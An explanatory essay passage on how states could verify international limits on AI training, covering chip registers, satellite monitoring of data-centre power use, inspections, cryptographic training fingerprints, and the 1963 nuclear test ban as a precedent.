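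**Counting chips.** Each country would declare how many advanced chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would compare the declarations with factory output and sales records. This is feasible because few companies can make such chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells all the machines that print their finest patterns. Sales records and export licences already exist, but there is no international register. A country could hide chips it bought before the agreement, smuggled in or made in its own factories. The $160 million smuggling network that American prosecutors described in 2025 would have handled about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. That is too few for most frontier training runs, but several such networks could supply enough for one.

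Rival states can monitor each other's large data centres by looking for signs of their power use. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment and substations for a site that large, and Epoch AI already uses such images to estimate the capacity of the biggest data centres. This method works without the other side's consent. However, it can't distinguish training a model from answering customers' questions, and a government could split the chips among smaller sites or place them beside a steelworks that already uses a lot of power.

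Inspectors could visit data centres to match chips' serial numbers to the register, seal the racks and examine the cables. Training a very large model usually requires fast connections between thousands of chips, so a rule could limit those connections while leaving each chip free for smaller jobs. Nuclear inspectors have used seals and cameras for decades, but no country admits a rival's inspectors to its AI data centres. Developers would fear that the inspectors were there to steal model weights. Inspectors also can't examine sites they don't know about.

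**Checking what the chips computed.** In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model during training, a short code that changes if any of the model's weights change. The developer would keep a full record of the training, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. If the developer had falsified 1% of the record, inspectors who checked 300 random pieces would have about a 95% chance of finding a false one. To protect the developer's secrets, they could work in a sealed facility that both countries trusted and report only whether the results matched.

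This last method still exists mostly as a design. Repeating a calculation on a different chip can give slightly different results, so inspectors would need to tell harmless rounding differences from cheating. Each government would also distrust security features that the other's companies built into the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing.

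States could check each other's compliance using several methods that do not share the same weakness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, describes six, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. A government that got around the chips' security features would still have to stop its engineers from reporting the violation. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

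Better algorithms would weaken any limit based on computing power. If they cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit to cover smaller sites, which are easier to hide.

The promises made in Shenzhen and sought in Geneva would be even harder to verify. A drone that needs a person's approval to strike can look identical to one that does not, and its owner can convert one into the other with a software update. Armed forces could keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each strike, but few would show them to an enemy during a war.

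### What made the 1963 test ban possible

For years the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, largely because of a dispute over inspections. Instruments of the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected that the inspectors would be spies and would allow at most three.

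In the summer of 1963, American and Soviet negotiators left underground tests out of a proposed test ban and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and radioactive fallout had alarmed the public. Neither country had to give up a weapon or stop developing new ones. Both went on testing underground for decades, and France and China refused to join.

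The test ban suggests that rivals can agree while they compete if they share a fear and limit the agreement to what each can check for itself. The second condition is hard to meet for AI, because a forbidden training run is harder to detect from a distance than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Satellites could help enforce a cap on the size of data centres, but the cap would also restrict ordinary commercial AI. A narrower limit on dangerous training would require the kind of inspection that Khrushchev refused.
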